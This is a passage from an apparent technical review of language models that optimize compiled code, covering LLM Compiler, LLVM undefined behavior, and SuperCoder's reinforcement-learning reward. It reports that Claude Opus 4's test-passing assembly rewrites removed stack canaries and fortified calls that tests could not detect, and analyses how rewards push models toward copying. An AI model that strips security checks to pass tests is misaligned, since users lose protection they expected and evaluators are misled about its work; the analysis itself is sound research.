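That range was much wider for LLM Compiler. After training in compiler emulation, the 13-billion-parameter version wrote code that compiled for 95.6% of a sample from MiBench, but exactly matched the compiler's for only 20.0%. This test was harder, with random pass lists and longer code. About three quarters of the outputs were neither confirmed nor ruled out as correct.

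#### A wrong constant

Two errors in the 2023 paper show how code can compile, look right and still be wrong. In the first, a function stores the number 3,718,042,838,174,166,437 in 64 bits and returns only the lowest eight bits. The function takes no input, so the compiler can work out the result in advance, which is called constant folding.

The lowest eight bits are the remainder after division by 256. Since 100,000,000 is a multiple of 256, only the last eight digits matter:

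74,166,437 = 289,712 × 256 + 165.

The function should return 165, but the model's version returned 1. The model had evidently learned that such a function reduces to a single constant, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Running the function once would expose the mistake, while comparing the text would make it look trivial because the two versions differ in one number.

The second error comes from another model, which the team trained to imitate one named pass at a time. The input code negates a number twice and stores the result, which is the original number. The model correctly removed both negations but stored 0, so its code is wrong for every input except 0.

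### The deleted loop

Cummins and colleagues give a third example, which they call an unsafe optimization. Their C function starts i at 2, adds one for as long as `i * i < y`, and then returns 2 whatever the loop did. LLVM kept the loop, but the model deleted it, so its version returns 2 immediately. The researchers object that if y is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, the loop never ends and the original function never returns.

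That would be true if multiplication wrapped round on overflow, as it does on ordinary processors, because the result could never exceed the largest 32-bit number. But in the IR, the multiplication carries the flag `nsw`, for "no signed wrap". If an operation with this flag overflows, it produces what LLVM's manual on undefined behavior calls poison, an erroneous value that spreads to almost everything calculated from it. Branching on poison is undefined behavior, and a compiler doesn't have to preserve any of the behavior of a run that reaches such a branch.

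With y at 2,147,483,647, the loop proceeds as follows:

1. From i = 2 to i = 46,340, the square fits into 32 bits and isn't larger than y, so the loop continues.
2. At i = 46,341, the square is 2,147,488,281. This is too large for 32 bits, so the product is poison.
3. The comparison with y is then poison too, and the branch that depends on it is undefined.

The program therefore reaches undefined behavior on the 46,340th test instead of running forever. The original function has no defined result for this y, so a version that returns 2 is acceptable.

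The same reasoning covers every other y. The loop in the IR ends as soon as i² is greater than y. (The C version ends when they are equal, so it isn't an exact translation, but the conclusion is the same.) If y is below 2,147,395,600, the square of 46,340, the loop ends normally and the function returns 2. For the 88,048 values of y from that number up, the behavior is undefined. The model's function therefore returns the same result as the original wherever the original's result is defined, so LLVM's rules permit the deletion.

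Compiler writers call such a replacement a refinement. *Juggling Knives or Adding Definedness to Combat Undefined Behavior* explains that a compiler may make a program more defined but never less. So it could not replace a function that just returns 2 with one that contains this loop.

The deletion was probably legal for a second reason. The C standard, as quoted by Patel (2020), in *[LangRef] Define mustprogress attribute*, lets a compiler assume that a loop terminates if its condition isn't a constant and it does no input or output, or anything else that other parts of the system could observe. This loop meets those conditions. Patel adds that LLVM's IR at the time assumed some form of progress in every language, which caused errors in programs written in languages that don't guarantee it. Cummins and colleagues used LLVM 10, which predates Patel's change.

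LLVM has since dropped that general assumption. According to the announcement *LLVM now assume functions may not return*, it keeps a call to a function containing the C loop `while(1);`, which earlier versions could remove. Under the newer rules, deleting the loop in the example would be wrong if the multiplication had no `nsw` flag and nothing else in the IR guaranteed progress, because the loop would then run forever when y is at its maximum.

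LLVM may have kept the loop only because it couldn't calculate the number of iterations, which depends on the square root of y. Its loop-deletion pass relies on an analysis that calculates this number. A compiler is always allowed to keep a loop, even one it could legally delete.

The model may have produced a legal rewrite by luck, since nothing suggests that it worked through the overflow rules. But a differential test could have counted its answer as a fault, because on a real processor the compiled loop would keep running at the largest y while the model's function returned 2. Tests can therefore reject legal rewrites, in addition to accepting illegal ones. Judging the 21.9% properly would require this kind of reasoning for thousands of functions, which is work for an automated solver.

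#### Two passes that disagree

Poison has also caused problems between LLVM's own passes. A pass called loop unswitching takes a test whose result never changes during a loop and moves it in front of the loop, so that the program performs it once instead of in every iteration. But if the loop runs zero times, the new program performs a test that the original never did. If the tested value is poison, the move introduces undefined behavior.

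LLVM's remedy is an instruction called `freeze`, which turns poison into an arbitrary but fixed value before the test. Before `freeze` was added, unswitching was correct only if branching on poison was harmless, while another pass, global value numbering, was correct only if such a branch was undefined behavior. Running both could break a program even if each was correct under its own assumption. In 2017, researchers found an LLVM bug of this kind. Each pass therefore has to preserve the program's meaning under a definition that all the passes share.

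### Checking by a round trip

LLM Compiler also learned disassembly, which means translating assembly back into IR. A programmer could use this to optimize an old library together with new code, or to move the library to another type of processor. For this task the model has to write the IR itself, because the compiler only translates from IR to assembly.

Cummins and colleagues checked the result with a round trip. The model turns the assembly into IR, the compiler turns that IR back into assembly, and the check accepts the IR if the new assembly matches the old character for character. The check needs no test inputs and works even for code that can't run on its own.

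Few outputs pass the check. The 13-billion-parameter model produced IR that the compiler could translate back for 905 (45%) of 2,015 pieces of assembly from MiBench. The reported rate of exact matches is 13.8%, but the paper's wording leaves unclear whether this is a share of all 2,015 pieces (about 278) or of the 905 (about 125). GPT-4 Turbo produced IR that the compiler could translate back for 127 pieces, with no exact matches.

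Much of the rejected IR may be correct. For example, if the model adds two numbers in the opposite order, the compiler may put them in different registers, so the texts no longer match. Cummins and colleagues therefore treat the number of exact matches as a lower bound on correctness.

They also state that the IR is correct whenever it compiles back to identical assembly, but this shows only that the assembly is a valid translation of the IR. Someone who wants to keep optimizing the IR needs the opposite guarantee, that the IR preserves everything the assembly does. In their printed example, the assembly adds two integers with `addl`, which wraps around on overflow, while the IR uses `add nsw`, which gives poison on overflow. A plain `add` would compile to the same `addl`, so the round trip can't distinguish between the two IR instructions.

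Suppose the library's assembly computes n + 1 and checks whether the result is larger than n. When n is the largest integer, the addition wraps and the check fails. The programmer may have added the check to detect this overflow. If the recovered IR uses `add nsw`, a later pass may treat n + 1 as always larger than n and delete the check. The IR would have passed the round trip, but the optimized library would have lost its protection against overflow.

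### What a pass-choosing model gives up

A model that only chooses among LLVM's existing passes is limited to the programs those passes can produce. It cannot make the PIE edit that replaced two sorts with a single scan, because no standard pass recognizes that a program sorts a list only to find its largest or smallest item. For a similar reason, it cannot replace `cin` with `scanf`. Changes to algorithms and to input and output made up 60% of the changes in the sample that Shypula and colleagues classified by hand.

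Choosing compiler passes also can't produce the smaller arrays in that sample, and here the restriction protects the user. A compiler won't cut an array from a million entries to a thousand unless it can prove that the program never needs the rest. Even a programmer who knows the rest isn't needed can't convey that through a list of passes.

LLM Compiler's choices were narrower still, because Cummins and colleagues ran every pass with its default settings. The model could select LLVM's loop-unrolling pass but couldn't set how many times to copy the loop's body.

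Compilers can miss even very small improvements. A peephole optimization replaces a few related instructions with more efficient ones, as in the double negation above. LLVM contains a great many rules for such replacements, each written for a particular pattern. If nobody has written the rule for a pattern, LLVM won't make the replacement, whatever order its passes run in. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Missed Peephole Optimizations* (2025) describes using language models to look for missing rules. A model's suggestion could become a permanent rule in the compiler. Engineers would have to verify the rule only once, and programmers could benefit from it without running the model.

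## How does reinforcement learning train a model to beat gcc -O3?

A model that chooses compiler passes can make only the changes that compiler engineers wrote. To make other changes, it has to write code itself. One option is to rewrite the assembly that the compiler produces. No compiler pass runs after that, so the processor executes the model's code as written.

In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula et al. (2022) collected more than 25,000 x86-64 functions from open-source projects and trained a neural network to rewrite them to run faster than gcc -O3's output. The paper was first posted in 2021, two years before PIE, which has the same lead author. Its method, SILO (Self Imitation Learning for Optimization), trains the network to imitate the best programs it has found itself. SILO beat gcc 10.3 at -O3 on 5.9% of the test functions, over five times the rate of a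 standard policy-gradient method, a basic form of reinforcement learning.

Four years later, RL did much better in SuperCoder, which Wei and colleagues first posted in May 2025 and revised in January 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a more refined policy-gradient method.

### The programs

Each prompt contains a C program, the assembly that gcc -O3 makes from it, and a request for "highly optimized x86-64 assembly code" with no comments or other text. The prompt leaves out the tests, so the model can't simply print the expected answers.

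Wei and colleagues sampled 7,872 training programs and 200 evaluation programs from CodeNet, which holds over 8 million C and C++ submissions. The average program has 22 lines of C, 130 lines of assembly and about nine tests. During training, neither the prompt nor the answer could exceed 2,000 tokens, which ruled out long programs.

### The reward

SuperCoder's reward combines correctness and speed in one number:

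reward = 0, if the new program doesn't compile or fails any test;
reward = (old time) / (new time), if it passes every test.

The reward is about 1 for an exact copy of gcc's assembly, 1.4 for a correct program that runs 1.4× as fast, and less than 1 for a correct program that runs slower. A program that passes only eight of nine tests gets no reward.

Wei and colleagues describe SuperCoder as among the first uses of RL to make a language model's code run faster while keeping it correct. Chambon and colleagues list an earlier method with this kind of reward, *Performance-Aligned LLMs* (Nichols and others, 2024), which gave incorrect code a failure reward and gave correct code a higher reward the faster it ran. SuperCoder's starting point was less common, because gcc had already optimized every program at -O3, its highest standard level.

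### From a reward to a better model

Reinforcement learning raises the probabilities of tokens in programs that received a higher reward than expected, and lowers them in programs that received a lower one. The advantage, A, is the reward minus the expected reward.

Wei and colleagues mainly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 1.1 for some program and the candidate's reward is 1.4, the advantage is 0.3. If the candidate fails a test, its reward is 0 and the advantage is −1.1.

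PPO also limits how far one result can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Training tries to increase the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 and the advantage is positive. Raising the probability to 0.60 increases this quantity, but going beyond 0.60 brings no further increase. If the advantage is negative, the same applies to lowering the probability below 0.40. A single program that looked fast because of a lucky timing therefore has a limited effect.

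The training run was short. It made one pass through the training programs, using 16 per update, for a total of 492 updates. The team ran it on one machine with four Nvidia A100 processors.

They also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes several candidates for the same program, five in this case, and the advantage of each depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. A few invented groups show what this does to a model that is tempted to copy gcc's assembly:

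| Rewards in the group | Average | Copy's reward minus average | 1.4× program's reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.68 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.08 | −0.08 | +0.32 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | none in group |

While many candidates still fail, a copy scores above the group's average, so training encourages copying. Once failures are rare, a single faster candidate is enough to put copies below the average. But if all five candidates are copies, the model has nothing useful to learn from. Noise in real timings makes this slightly worse, because GRPO in its usual form divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Five copies that score between 0.99 and 1.01 then produce advantages about as large as those in a group with real failures and successes, and the model learns from noise.

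Ramasubramanian and colleagues' small model ended up copying PIE's slow programs when they trained it on them with GRPO and the same kind of reward. SuperCoder avoided this, and three quarters of its evaluation programs ran at least 1.17× as fast as gcc's version. This is probably because SuperCoder could more easily find faster programs by chance. Only 2.1% of the small model's rewrites were both correct and faster before training, so most GRPO groups would have contained none. In assembly, a model can apply the same small edit, such as removing a routine safety check that gcc inserts, to many different programs, so it may discover that edit early and often.

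### What training changed

The team reports averages over five runs:

| Model | Compiled | Passed every test | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 77.9% | 61.4% | 1.10× |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.5% | 92.5% | 1.39× |
| RL with GRPO | 95.0% | 94.7% | 1.44× |
| RL with PPO (SuperCoder) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.46× |

Before training, the model got 61.4% of the programs right but made at most a quarter of them faster, so it presumably often returned gcc's assembly with little change. After PPO, the median speedup was 1.35×, and a quarter of the programs ran at least 1.64× as fast. SILO's 5.9% is much smaller, but SILO worked on functions from real software, whereas SuperCoder works on whole contest programs, including the code that reads the input and prints the answer.

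SuperCoder's starting model had also learned from a great deal of code before Wei and colleagues began training it with RL. That may be why a policy-gradient method succeeded in 2025 after doing badly in 2021, because RL can only reinforce good programs that the model already writes sometimes.

#### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

Supervised fine-tuning achieved about 80% of the improvement in mean speedup that PPO did. Since nobody had written faster assembly for these programs, Wei and colleagues had the untrained model make eight attempts at each one, then trained it to imitate the best. This is similar to SILO. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which had worked poorly on PIE, perhaps because the models there lacked skill at the task. Here the model already had some skill, since it was imitating its own best attempts.

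The confidence intervals for imitation (1.39× ± 0.05) and RL (1.46× ± 0.12) overlap, so RL's advantage could be noise. The intervals also don't seem to include variation between training runs. PPO's pass rate is given as 95.0% ± 0.0, and five separately trained models are unlikely to all pass exactly 190 of 200 programs. The five runs are almost certainly repeated evaluations of one trained model, and a second training run might give a different speedup.

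The untrained model's best speedup in eight attempts was close to SuperCoder's in a single attempt. So much of the gain from training came from making the model write on its first try what it could already write in eight. This still saves time, because each attempt has to be generated, compiled and tested. SuperCoder also improved with more attempts, reaching 1.93× with eight, which suggests that training hadn't left it repeating one safe answer.

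#### Partial credit

Wei and colleagues tried one other reward. It gave −1 to a program that didn't compile, partial credit for passing some of the tests, and 1 + α × speedup for passing all of them. The mean speedup was 1.38×, and whether α was 5 or 10 made little difference.

The relative sizes of the rewards may explain why α hardly mattered. With α = 5, a copy earns 6 and a 1.4× program earns 8, so moving from a compile error to a copy adds 7 points and moving from a copy to the faster program adds 2, a ratio of 3.5. With α = 10, the steps are 12 and 4, a ratio of 3. Under the simple reward, they are 1 and 0.4, a ratio of 2.5. These ratios are similar, and training depends mostly on them because common versions of PPO rescale the advantages. The team concludes that rewarding the speedup directly is more effective. That may be true, but 1.38× lies within the interval around 1.46×, so the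 experiment is weak evidence against partial credit.

### How untrained models did

The team also tested 23 existing models without training them. Claude Opus 4 had the highest mean speedup, 1.43×, although only 51.5% of its programs passed. Its correct programs must have averaged about 1.8×, compared with roughly 1.5× for SuperCoder's. The general version of the 13-billion-parameter LLM Compiler came second at 1.34×. The version fine-tuned to choose compiler passes got only 2% of the programs right, so skill at choosing passes evidently didn't carry over to writing assembly.

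GPT-4o's errors show what makes assembly difficult. Of its programs, 81% compiled but only 5% passed. It repeatedly called `scanf` without first putting the arguments in the registers where the function reads them, a step the compiler handles in C. It also mismanaged the stack, the memory where functions keep temporary values, and sometimes changed the algorithm. An evolutionary method that repeatedly rewrote the prompt, with GPT-5 suggesting the revisions, raised GPT-4o's pass rate only to 7.5%.

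Some of the low scores are poor measures of ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% because it used its whole output discussing possible optimizations and never wrote the program. GPT-5 passed on only 12 of the 200 programs (6%), but its mean speedup of 1.13× implies that those 12 ran about three times as fast as gcc's versions.

Examples in the prompt didn't help these models either. With two examples, Claude Opus 4's code compiled more often (95% instead of 90%), but its pass rate fell from 51.5% to 15%.

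All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them, so the ranking reflects that period. The comparison between Qwen before and after training is less dated because it shows how the reward changed one fixed model.

### Editing gcc's code, or replacing gcc

Wei and colleagues also tested the models with only the C source, without gcc's assembly. SuperCoder got 95% of programs right when given gcc's assembly, but without it, none of its output compiled. Every prompt in its training had included gcc's assembly, so the new prompts were unfamiliar as well as harder. But LLM Compiler and the Claude models, which had no such training, also did much worse. The team concluded that language models could build on a compiler's output but could not yet replace the compiler.

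In *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), language models take on a task closer to the compiler's own, translating its intermediate representation into assembly. Their prompts are improved automatically from experience, and the learned rules include basic ones, such as where in the file a function's code belongs and how to write floating-point numbers in binary. In some cases the resulting assembly was faster than LLVM's -O3. For example, a model revising its own code needed only one `paddd` instruction inside a loop instead of two, where each `paddd` adds several pairs of integers at once. These are individual successes, and a compiler has to translate every program correctly.

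A model can also improve on its starting point by writing source code that -O3 can optimize well. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to write source code for scientific computing, with the code's measured speed on a real machine as the reward. Compiling with -O3 gave much higher rewards than -O0 but also made them erratic. A minor change in the source could stop the compiler from vectorizing a loop (handling several numbers with one instruction), and the speed would suddenly drop. After training, the model stopped trying to write vector instructions by hand and wrote plain loops that the compiler could vectorize, which was faster and more reliable. SuperCoder neither depends on a compiler's later decisions nor benefits from them.

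### When the reward and the reported speedup disagree

In training, a wrong program earns 0, but with fallback it counts as 1× in the reported average. That difference can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose policy A passes the tests 95% of the time with a speedup of 1.4×, and policy B passes 50% of the time with a speedup of 2.5×:

| Policy | Mean reward | Mean speedup with fallback |
|---|---|---|
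| A | 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 | 1.33 + 0.05 = 1.38× |
| B | 0.50 × 2.5 = 1.25 | 1.25 + 0.50 = 1.75× |

Training would push a model towards A, but B would look far better in the published results.

More generally, suppose a rewrite passes with probability p and is then s times as fast as the original. Its expected reward is ps, and its expected speedup with fallback is 1 + p(s − 1). Copying scores 1 on both, so attempting the rewrite has a higher expected reward only if p is greater than 1/s. A 2× rewrite has to pass more than half the time, and a 1.25× rewrite more than 80% of the time. With fallback, attempting a faster rewrite has a higher expected speedup than copying even if it passes only one time in a hundred.

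The published figures include cases of this. If every correct program is at least as fast as the gcc version, the mean reward equals the mean speedup minus the share of programs that fail. Some correct programs are probably slower, so the estimates below are upper limits on the mean reward.

| Model | Passed | Mean speedup with fallback | Estimated mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying gcc's assembly | 100% | 1.00× | 1.00 |
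| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 1.10× | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43× | 0.95 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46× | 1.41 |
| SuperCoder, two examples in the prompt | 90.5% | 1.59× | 1.50 |
| SuperCoder, four examples in the prompt | 81.0% | 1.54× | 1.35 |

Claude Opus 4 and SuperCoder have almost the same reported speedup, but Claude's estimated reward is lower than that of a program that copies its input. The same is true of the other 22 untrained models. SuperCoder has a higher reported speedup with four examples than with none, but probably a lower reward. The reward also helps explain why correctness rose from 61.4% to 95.0%. Turning a failure into a copy adds 1 to the reward, while turning a copy into a 1.4× program adds only 0.4, so a model trained this way gains most by keeping programs correct.

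Wei and colleagues could have made the two measures agree by giving failed programs a reward of 1. But a broken program would then get the same reward as a copy, and training would do little to make the model's code correct.

Which measure is better depends on the tests. If they catch every fault, the fallback measure describes what the user gets, and the reward makes the model too cautious. Repeated sampling would increase B's advantage. If its attempts were independent, at least one of eight would pass the tests for 255 programs in 256, and the average speedup would be about 2.5×.

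Caution matters more if the tests miss some faults. Suppose they let through one wrong program for every 49 they reject. Out of 1,000 programs from A, the tests reject 50 and accept 950, about one of which is wrong. Out of 1,000 from B, they reject 500 and accept 500, about ten of which are wrong. An accepted program from B is therefore about 19 times as likely to be wrong as one from A, and all ten of B's wrong programs would count as successes in the reported speedup.

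## What did the assembly tests let through?

Assembly passed SuperCoder's tests even after a model had removed security checks from it. Wei and colleagues compared passing rewrites with gcc's output, sorted the differences into classes, and listed these removals among the optimizations. The rewrites were Claude Opus 4's best of eight attempts at each program. Of the models the team hadn't trained, it produced the fastest code. The team didn't classify the edits made by SuperCoder itself, which was trained by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how often that model removes security checks.

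### What Claude changed

A program could fall into several of the nine classes. These were the five most common:

| Class | Share of programs | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Loop restructuring | 68.2% | Reordering or unrolling a loop |
| Arithmetic | 45.0% | Replacing a division with a shift |
| Address calculation | 30.5% | Simplifying how the program locates an array item |
| Stack canary removal | About 25% | Deleting a check for overflowing arrays |
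| Simpler algorithm | About 25% | Calling the library's `strcmp` instead of custom code |

The other four were register allocation, lighter versions of library calls, specialized instructions, and the removal of branches. The evaluation set has 200 programs, but 68.2% of 200 isn't a whole number. All three exact shares match whole numbers of programs if the total is 151, so the team may have counted only the programs that passed. Canary removal would then affect nearly 40 programs.

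The classes describe how two pieces of assembly differ, which may have little to do with speed. One program in the paper counts down through possible divisors until one divides a number exactly, then prints it. Claude merged the loop's two blocks into one, which removed a jump that ran only once. The loop still performs the same divisions, which take most of its time. Claude also deleted the canary check and replaced a call to `__printf_chk` with plain `printf`.

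### What a stack canary does

A function keeps its local variables on the stack, close to the return address, which is where the processor continues when the function ends. C doesn't check array bounds. If a program reads a name into a 16-byte array with `scanf("%s", name)` and someone types 40 characters, the extra ones spill into memory beyond the array and may overwrite the return address. An attacker can choose those characters to make the processor continue at an address they picked.

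A stack canary is an extra value that lies in the way of such an overflow. Red Hat's *use compiler flags stack protection gcc and clang* (2022) notes that the program sets this value at run time, so an attacker presumably doesn't know it. The protection has three steps:

1. When the function starts, it copies the secret value onto the stack between its local variables and the return address.
2. An overflow that runs from an array up to the return address overwrites the copy on the way.
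3. Before the function returns, it compares the copy with the original. If they differ, the program aborts, as Kees Cook (2014), in *-fstack-protector-strong*, explains.

Claude's version of the divisor program lacks the three instructions that gcc's version uses for the third step. Those instructions load the copy, subtract the original from it, and jump to the failure code if the result isn't zero.

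Ordinary tests can't detect this change. As long as no array overflows, the copy stays intact and both versions print the same output. To catch it, a test would have to supply an oversized input and check that the program aborts, but contest tests stay within the limits in the problem statement.

The tests catch a canary that a model has only partly removed. Wei and colleagues count missing canary setup among GPT-4o's correctness failures. If a function skips the setup but keeps the check, it compares the secret value with whatever was already in memory, and the program almost always aborts. A model can therefore pass by keeping the whole canary or by deleting all of it.

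### What a checked call does

`__printf_chk` belongs to a separate protection called `_FORTIFY_SOURCE`, which replaces some library calls with versions that make extra checks. According to Airbus Seclab's *gcc compilation*, level 2 adds security features to the C library's memory and string functions, and level 3 also tries to detect overflows in variables whose length isn't fixed.

With `printf`, the risk comes from the format string, the text that tells it what to print. If that string contains `%n`, `printf` writes a number into memory. A program that uses a user's text as the format string therefore lets the user change the program's data by including `%n`. The checked version aborts when it finds `%n` in a format string stored in writable memory. Otherwise it prints the same text as plain `printf`, so tests give the same result with either version.

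Wei and colleagues put this change in the same class as replacing `__isoc99_scanf` with `scanf`. That replacement has nothing to do with security; the two functions differ only in how they read a few rare format codes.

### Is a canary part of what the program does?

One reason to treat these protections as required behavior is that someone who compiles a program with canaries wants it to stop when an array overflows, and a rewrite that keeps running has lost that protection. OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* recommends turning on both `-fstack-protector-strong` and `_FORTIFY_SOURCE` in all cases. A program can also become less secure without any change in its output. A 2020 review of *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* discusses compiler optimizations that introduce vulnerabilities. In a familiar example, a program overwrites a password in memory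 after using it. The compiler may delete that write because nothing reads the memory again, which leaves the password in place.

The opposing argument is that removing the canary is a legal refinement of the C program, like the model's deletion of a loop in Meta's 2023 paper. A canary check fails only after a buffer overflow, and C leaves the result of an overflow undefined. On every run where C defines the result, the program does the same thing with or without the canary. The GCC manual's chapter *3.13 Program Instrumentation Options* also describes checks against stack smashing as instrumentation added to the code that GCC normally generates.

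In the divisor program, neither protection could have stopped an attack. The function has only eight bytes for local variables below its canary, enough for two integers, and `scanf("%d", &n)` writes exactly four bytes. The function probably has a canary only because the rule for adding one is cautious. According to Microchip's *6.7.1.1 Stack-protector Options*, which documents the company's own compiler, `-fstack-protector-strong` adds a canary to any function that contains an array or takes the address of a local variable, as `&n` does. The format string is a constant in the program, so no user can put `%n` into it. The canary is useful in other contest programs that read text into local arrays.

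The disagreement is about what the rewrite has to match. Wei and colleagues aim for strict equivalence with gcc's assembly. The C program has no defined result on an oversized input, but gcc's assembly may have one, which is to abort. Removing the canary therefore falls short of the team's goal if oversized inputs are allowed, but is legitimate if they aren't. In that case, the removal would also pass a formal proof that covered only allowed inputs.

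Losing this protection hardly matters for contest programs that nobody attacks, but most users would want to keep it in a program that opens files from strangers. Removing the checks is also poor evidence that a model can optimize better than gcc, because gcc leaves them out when a user asks it to.

### Could gcc have used `popcnt`?

Wei and colleagues' main example of an optimization beyond what the compiler can do involves a function that counts the 1s in a 64-bit number. The function adds the lowest bit to a total, shifts the number right by one place, and repeats until the number is zero. Claude replaced the loop with a single instruction, `popcnt`. In the first version of their paper, the team wrote that gcc -O3 can't make this kind of rewrite.

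However, plain `gcc -O3` can't use `popcnt`. By default, gcc compiles for a generic x86-64 processor, and `popcnt` isn't in any of the four instruction sets that GCC's *3.21.54 x86 Options* lists for that processor. The entry for Intel's Core 2 doesn't include the instruction either, but the entry for its successor, Nehalem, does. According to an older edition of the GCC manual, the compiler won't generate code that can't run on the default machine unless the user names another with `-march`. The `-mpopcnt` switch permits just this instruction.

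When allowed to use the `popcnt` instruction, gcc can make such a rewrite. In *Pop goes the...population count?*, Godbolt (2025) compiled a bit-counting loop for Westmere, an Intel design from 2010, and both gcc and Clang replaced the entire loop with `popcnt`. This shows that gcc can recognize what a loop computes and replace it, contrary to what the team wrote. The test doesn't show that gcc would convert the team's loop, because Godbolt's loop clears the lowest 1 in each round instead of shifting, and he warns that compilers recognize only some ways of writing this function.

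The tutorial for *STOKE*, a superoptimizer that searches by making random changes, uses nearly the same function as this example. Its listing of gcc's output has the same instructions in the same order, apart from padding. Its answer is also the same `popcnt`, which cut the running time of a test program from 1.046 to 0.133 seconds. Alex Aiken co-wrote both *SuperCoder* and the 2013 paper that introduced STOKE. The tutorial is public, so Claude may have seen this problem and its solution during training. In *Paper*, a post to the discussion group comp.compilers, Levine (2025) called the example "contrived".

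### Choosing fair compiler flags

With both canaries and `popcnt`, the model could ignore a requirement that the gcc baseline had to meet. The baseline had to run on any x86-64 processor and, judging by the printed listing, include security checks. `-O3` doesn't add canaries or checked calls by itself, so the team's copy of gcc probably came from a Linux distribution such as Ubuntu, which turns both on by default. The flag `-fno-stack-protector` turns off canaries, and `-U_FORTIFY_SOURCE` turns off checked calls.

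A fair comparison holds both sides to the same requirements, and there are at least two ways to do that:

| Goal | Baseline | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest program for this machine | `gcc -O3 -march=native -fno-stack-protector -U_FORTIFY_SOURCE` | Use any instruction the machine has and leave out the checks |
| A protected program that runs on any x86-64 machine | `gcc -O3` with both protections on | Use only generic instructions and keep the checks |

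SuperCoder's evaluation uses the second row's baseline but allows the freedom of the first row. The first row's baseline could be considerably faster for some programs, because `-march=native` lets gcc use vector instructions that handle eight 32-bit integers at a time on most recent processors, while the generic processor's handle four. The GCC manual warns that code compiled this way might not run on other machines. Claude's rewrite might not either, because it would stop with an error at the `popcnt` instruction on a processor that lacks it.

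Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on one machine may learn to exploit details of that machine, such as its cache size, so the speedups may not carry over to another. They discuss this as a risk to speed, whereas an unsupported instruction makes the program fail altogether.

### Full coverage and a wrong answer

The team reports that its tests reach 96.2% line coverage and 87.3% branch coverage. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of a program's yes-or-no decisions that occur in at least one test. It is often lower than line coverage, because tests can run every line without ever skipping an `if` block.

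These figures are high, but the tests can still miss faults. In an average program of 22 lines, about 0.8 lines never run in any test. If those lines handle a special case, a model can delete them and still pass. About one in eight branch outcomes also never occurs during testing.

The larger problem is the one seen with the sum formula, where a test ran every line and still missed the faults. The bit-counting function can go wrong in the same way:

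```c
int count_ones(unsigned long x) {
    return __builtin_popcount(x);
}
```

On 64-bit Linux, `x` has 64 bits, but `__builtin_popcount` accepts only 32, so the compiler silently drops the upper half. (The correct function is `__builtin_popcountl`.) Any single test runs the whole function, and there are no branches to miss, so coverage is complete. The results are still wrong for most large numbers:

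| x | Original loop | `count_ones` |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 13 | 13 |
| 4,294,967,295 | 32 | 32 |
| 4,294,967,296 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 13 | 9 |

A thousand tests with numbers up to a billion, a common limit in contest problems, would all pass. One random 64-bit number would almost certainly expose the fault. According to its tutorial, STOKE's search sometimes makes this mistake when no test value is longer than 32 bits, choosing `popcntl`, which reads only the lower half of the register. STOKE's developers therefore added larger values to the tests.

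Coverage also depends on which program the tests run. If a model adds a shortcut for small inputs, coverage measured on the original program can't show whether any test reaches the code after the shortcut, because the original doesn't have that branch.

#### When the original program is wrong

The expected outputs come from the original submissions, including faulty ones, which is a particular problem in assembly. A faulty C program may read a variable it never set, or an item just past the end of an array, and its output then depends on what gcc happened to place in that memory. A rewrite that stores its variables in a different order, perhaps because it no longer needs room for a canary, may print something else and fail the test, although C permits either result.

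These faulty programs are also the most likely to reveal a missing canary. If a submission overflows an array on one of its test inputs, gcc's version may abort while the rewrite keeps running and prints an answer. The test would detect the difference, but only if the team kept submissions that crash.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that tests may miss edge cases and that generated assembly may give wrong results or have undefined behavior. Levine was blunter about asking language models to rewrite compiled code and checking the result with tests: "It seems to me like asking for trouble".

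### Which edits made the programs faster?

Wei and colleagues could not attribute the speedup to particular kinds of edit, because a typical rewrite combines several and they can affect one another. For example, removing a canary may free a register for the loop to use.

Removing a canary probably saves very little time. Setting it up and checking it takes about six instructions, or a nanosecond or two on a 3 GHz processor. `main` runs once, so removing its canary would save around a millionth of the running time of a program that takes one or two milliseconds. The saving would matter only in a function that the program calls millions of times. Researchers could measure it by compiling the original programs with and without the protections and comparing the running times. If the difference is as small as this estimate, the removals gave up some security for almost no speed, and the measured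 speedups came from other edits.

Claude's edits may also be a poor guide to SuperCoder's. The main evaluation used programs that gain a lot from compiler optimization, but the team also tested both models on 200 programs drawn at random from CodeNet, with one attempt each. Claude's mean speedup fell from 1.43× in the main evaluation to 1.10× on the random programs, while SuperCoder's rose from 1.46× to 1.57×. Differences in correctness don't explain this. Failures count as 1×, so the average speedup of Claude's correct rewrites must have fallen from about 1.8× to 1.2×, while SuperCoder's rose slightly from about 1.5× to 1.6×. The two models therefore probably rely on different edits, and only Claude's have been classified.

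## How is speed made into a reward for models that write source code?

SuperCoder's reward divides the running time of gcc's program by that of the model's program. A model that writes C++ or Python often starts from only a problem statement, so there is no earlier program to compare its code with. Researchers then have to choose another baseline, such as the median human solution, and decide how to combine speed with correctness.

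The table shows what three possible rewards pay for four programs that attempt the same problem. The median human solution takes one second.

| Program | Running time | Speedup, if correct | Weighted sum | Faster than the median, if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, stops at once | 0.01 s | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
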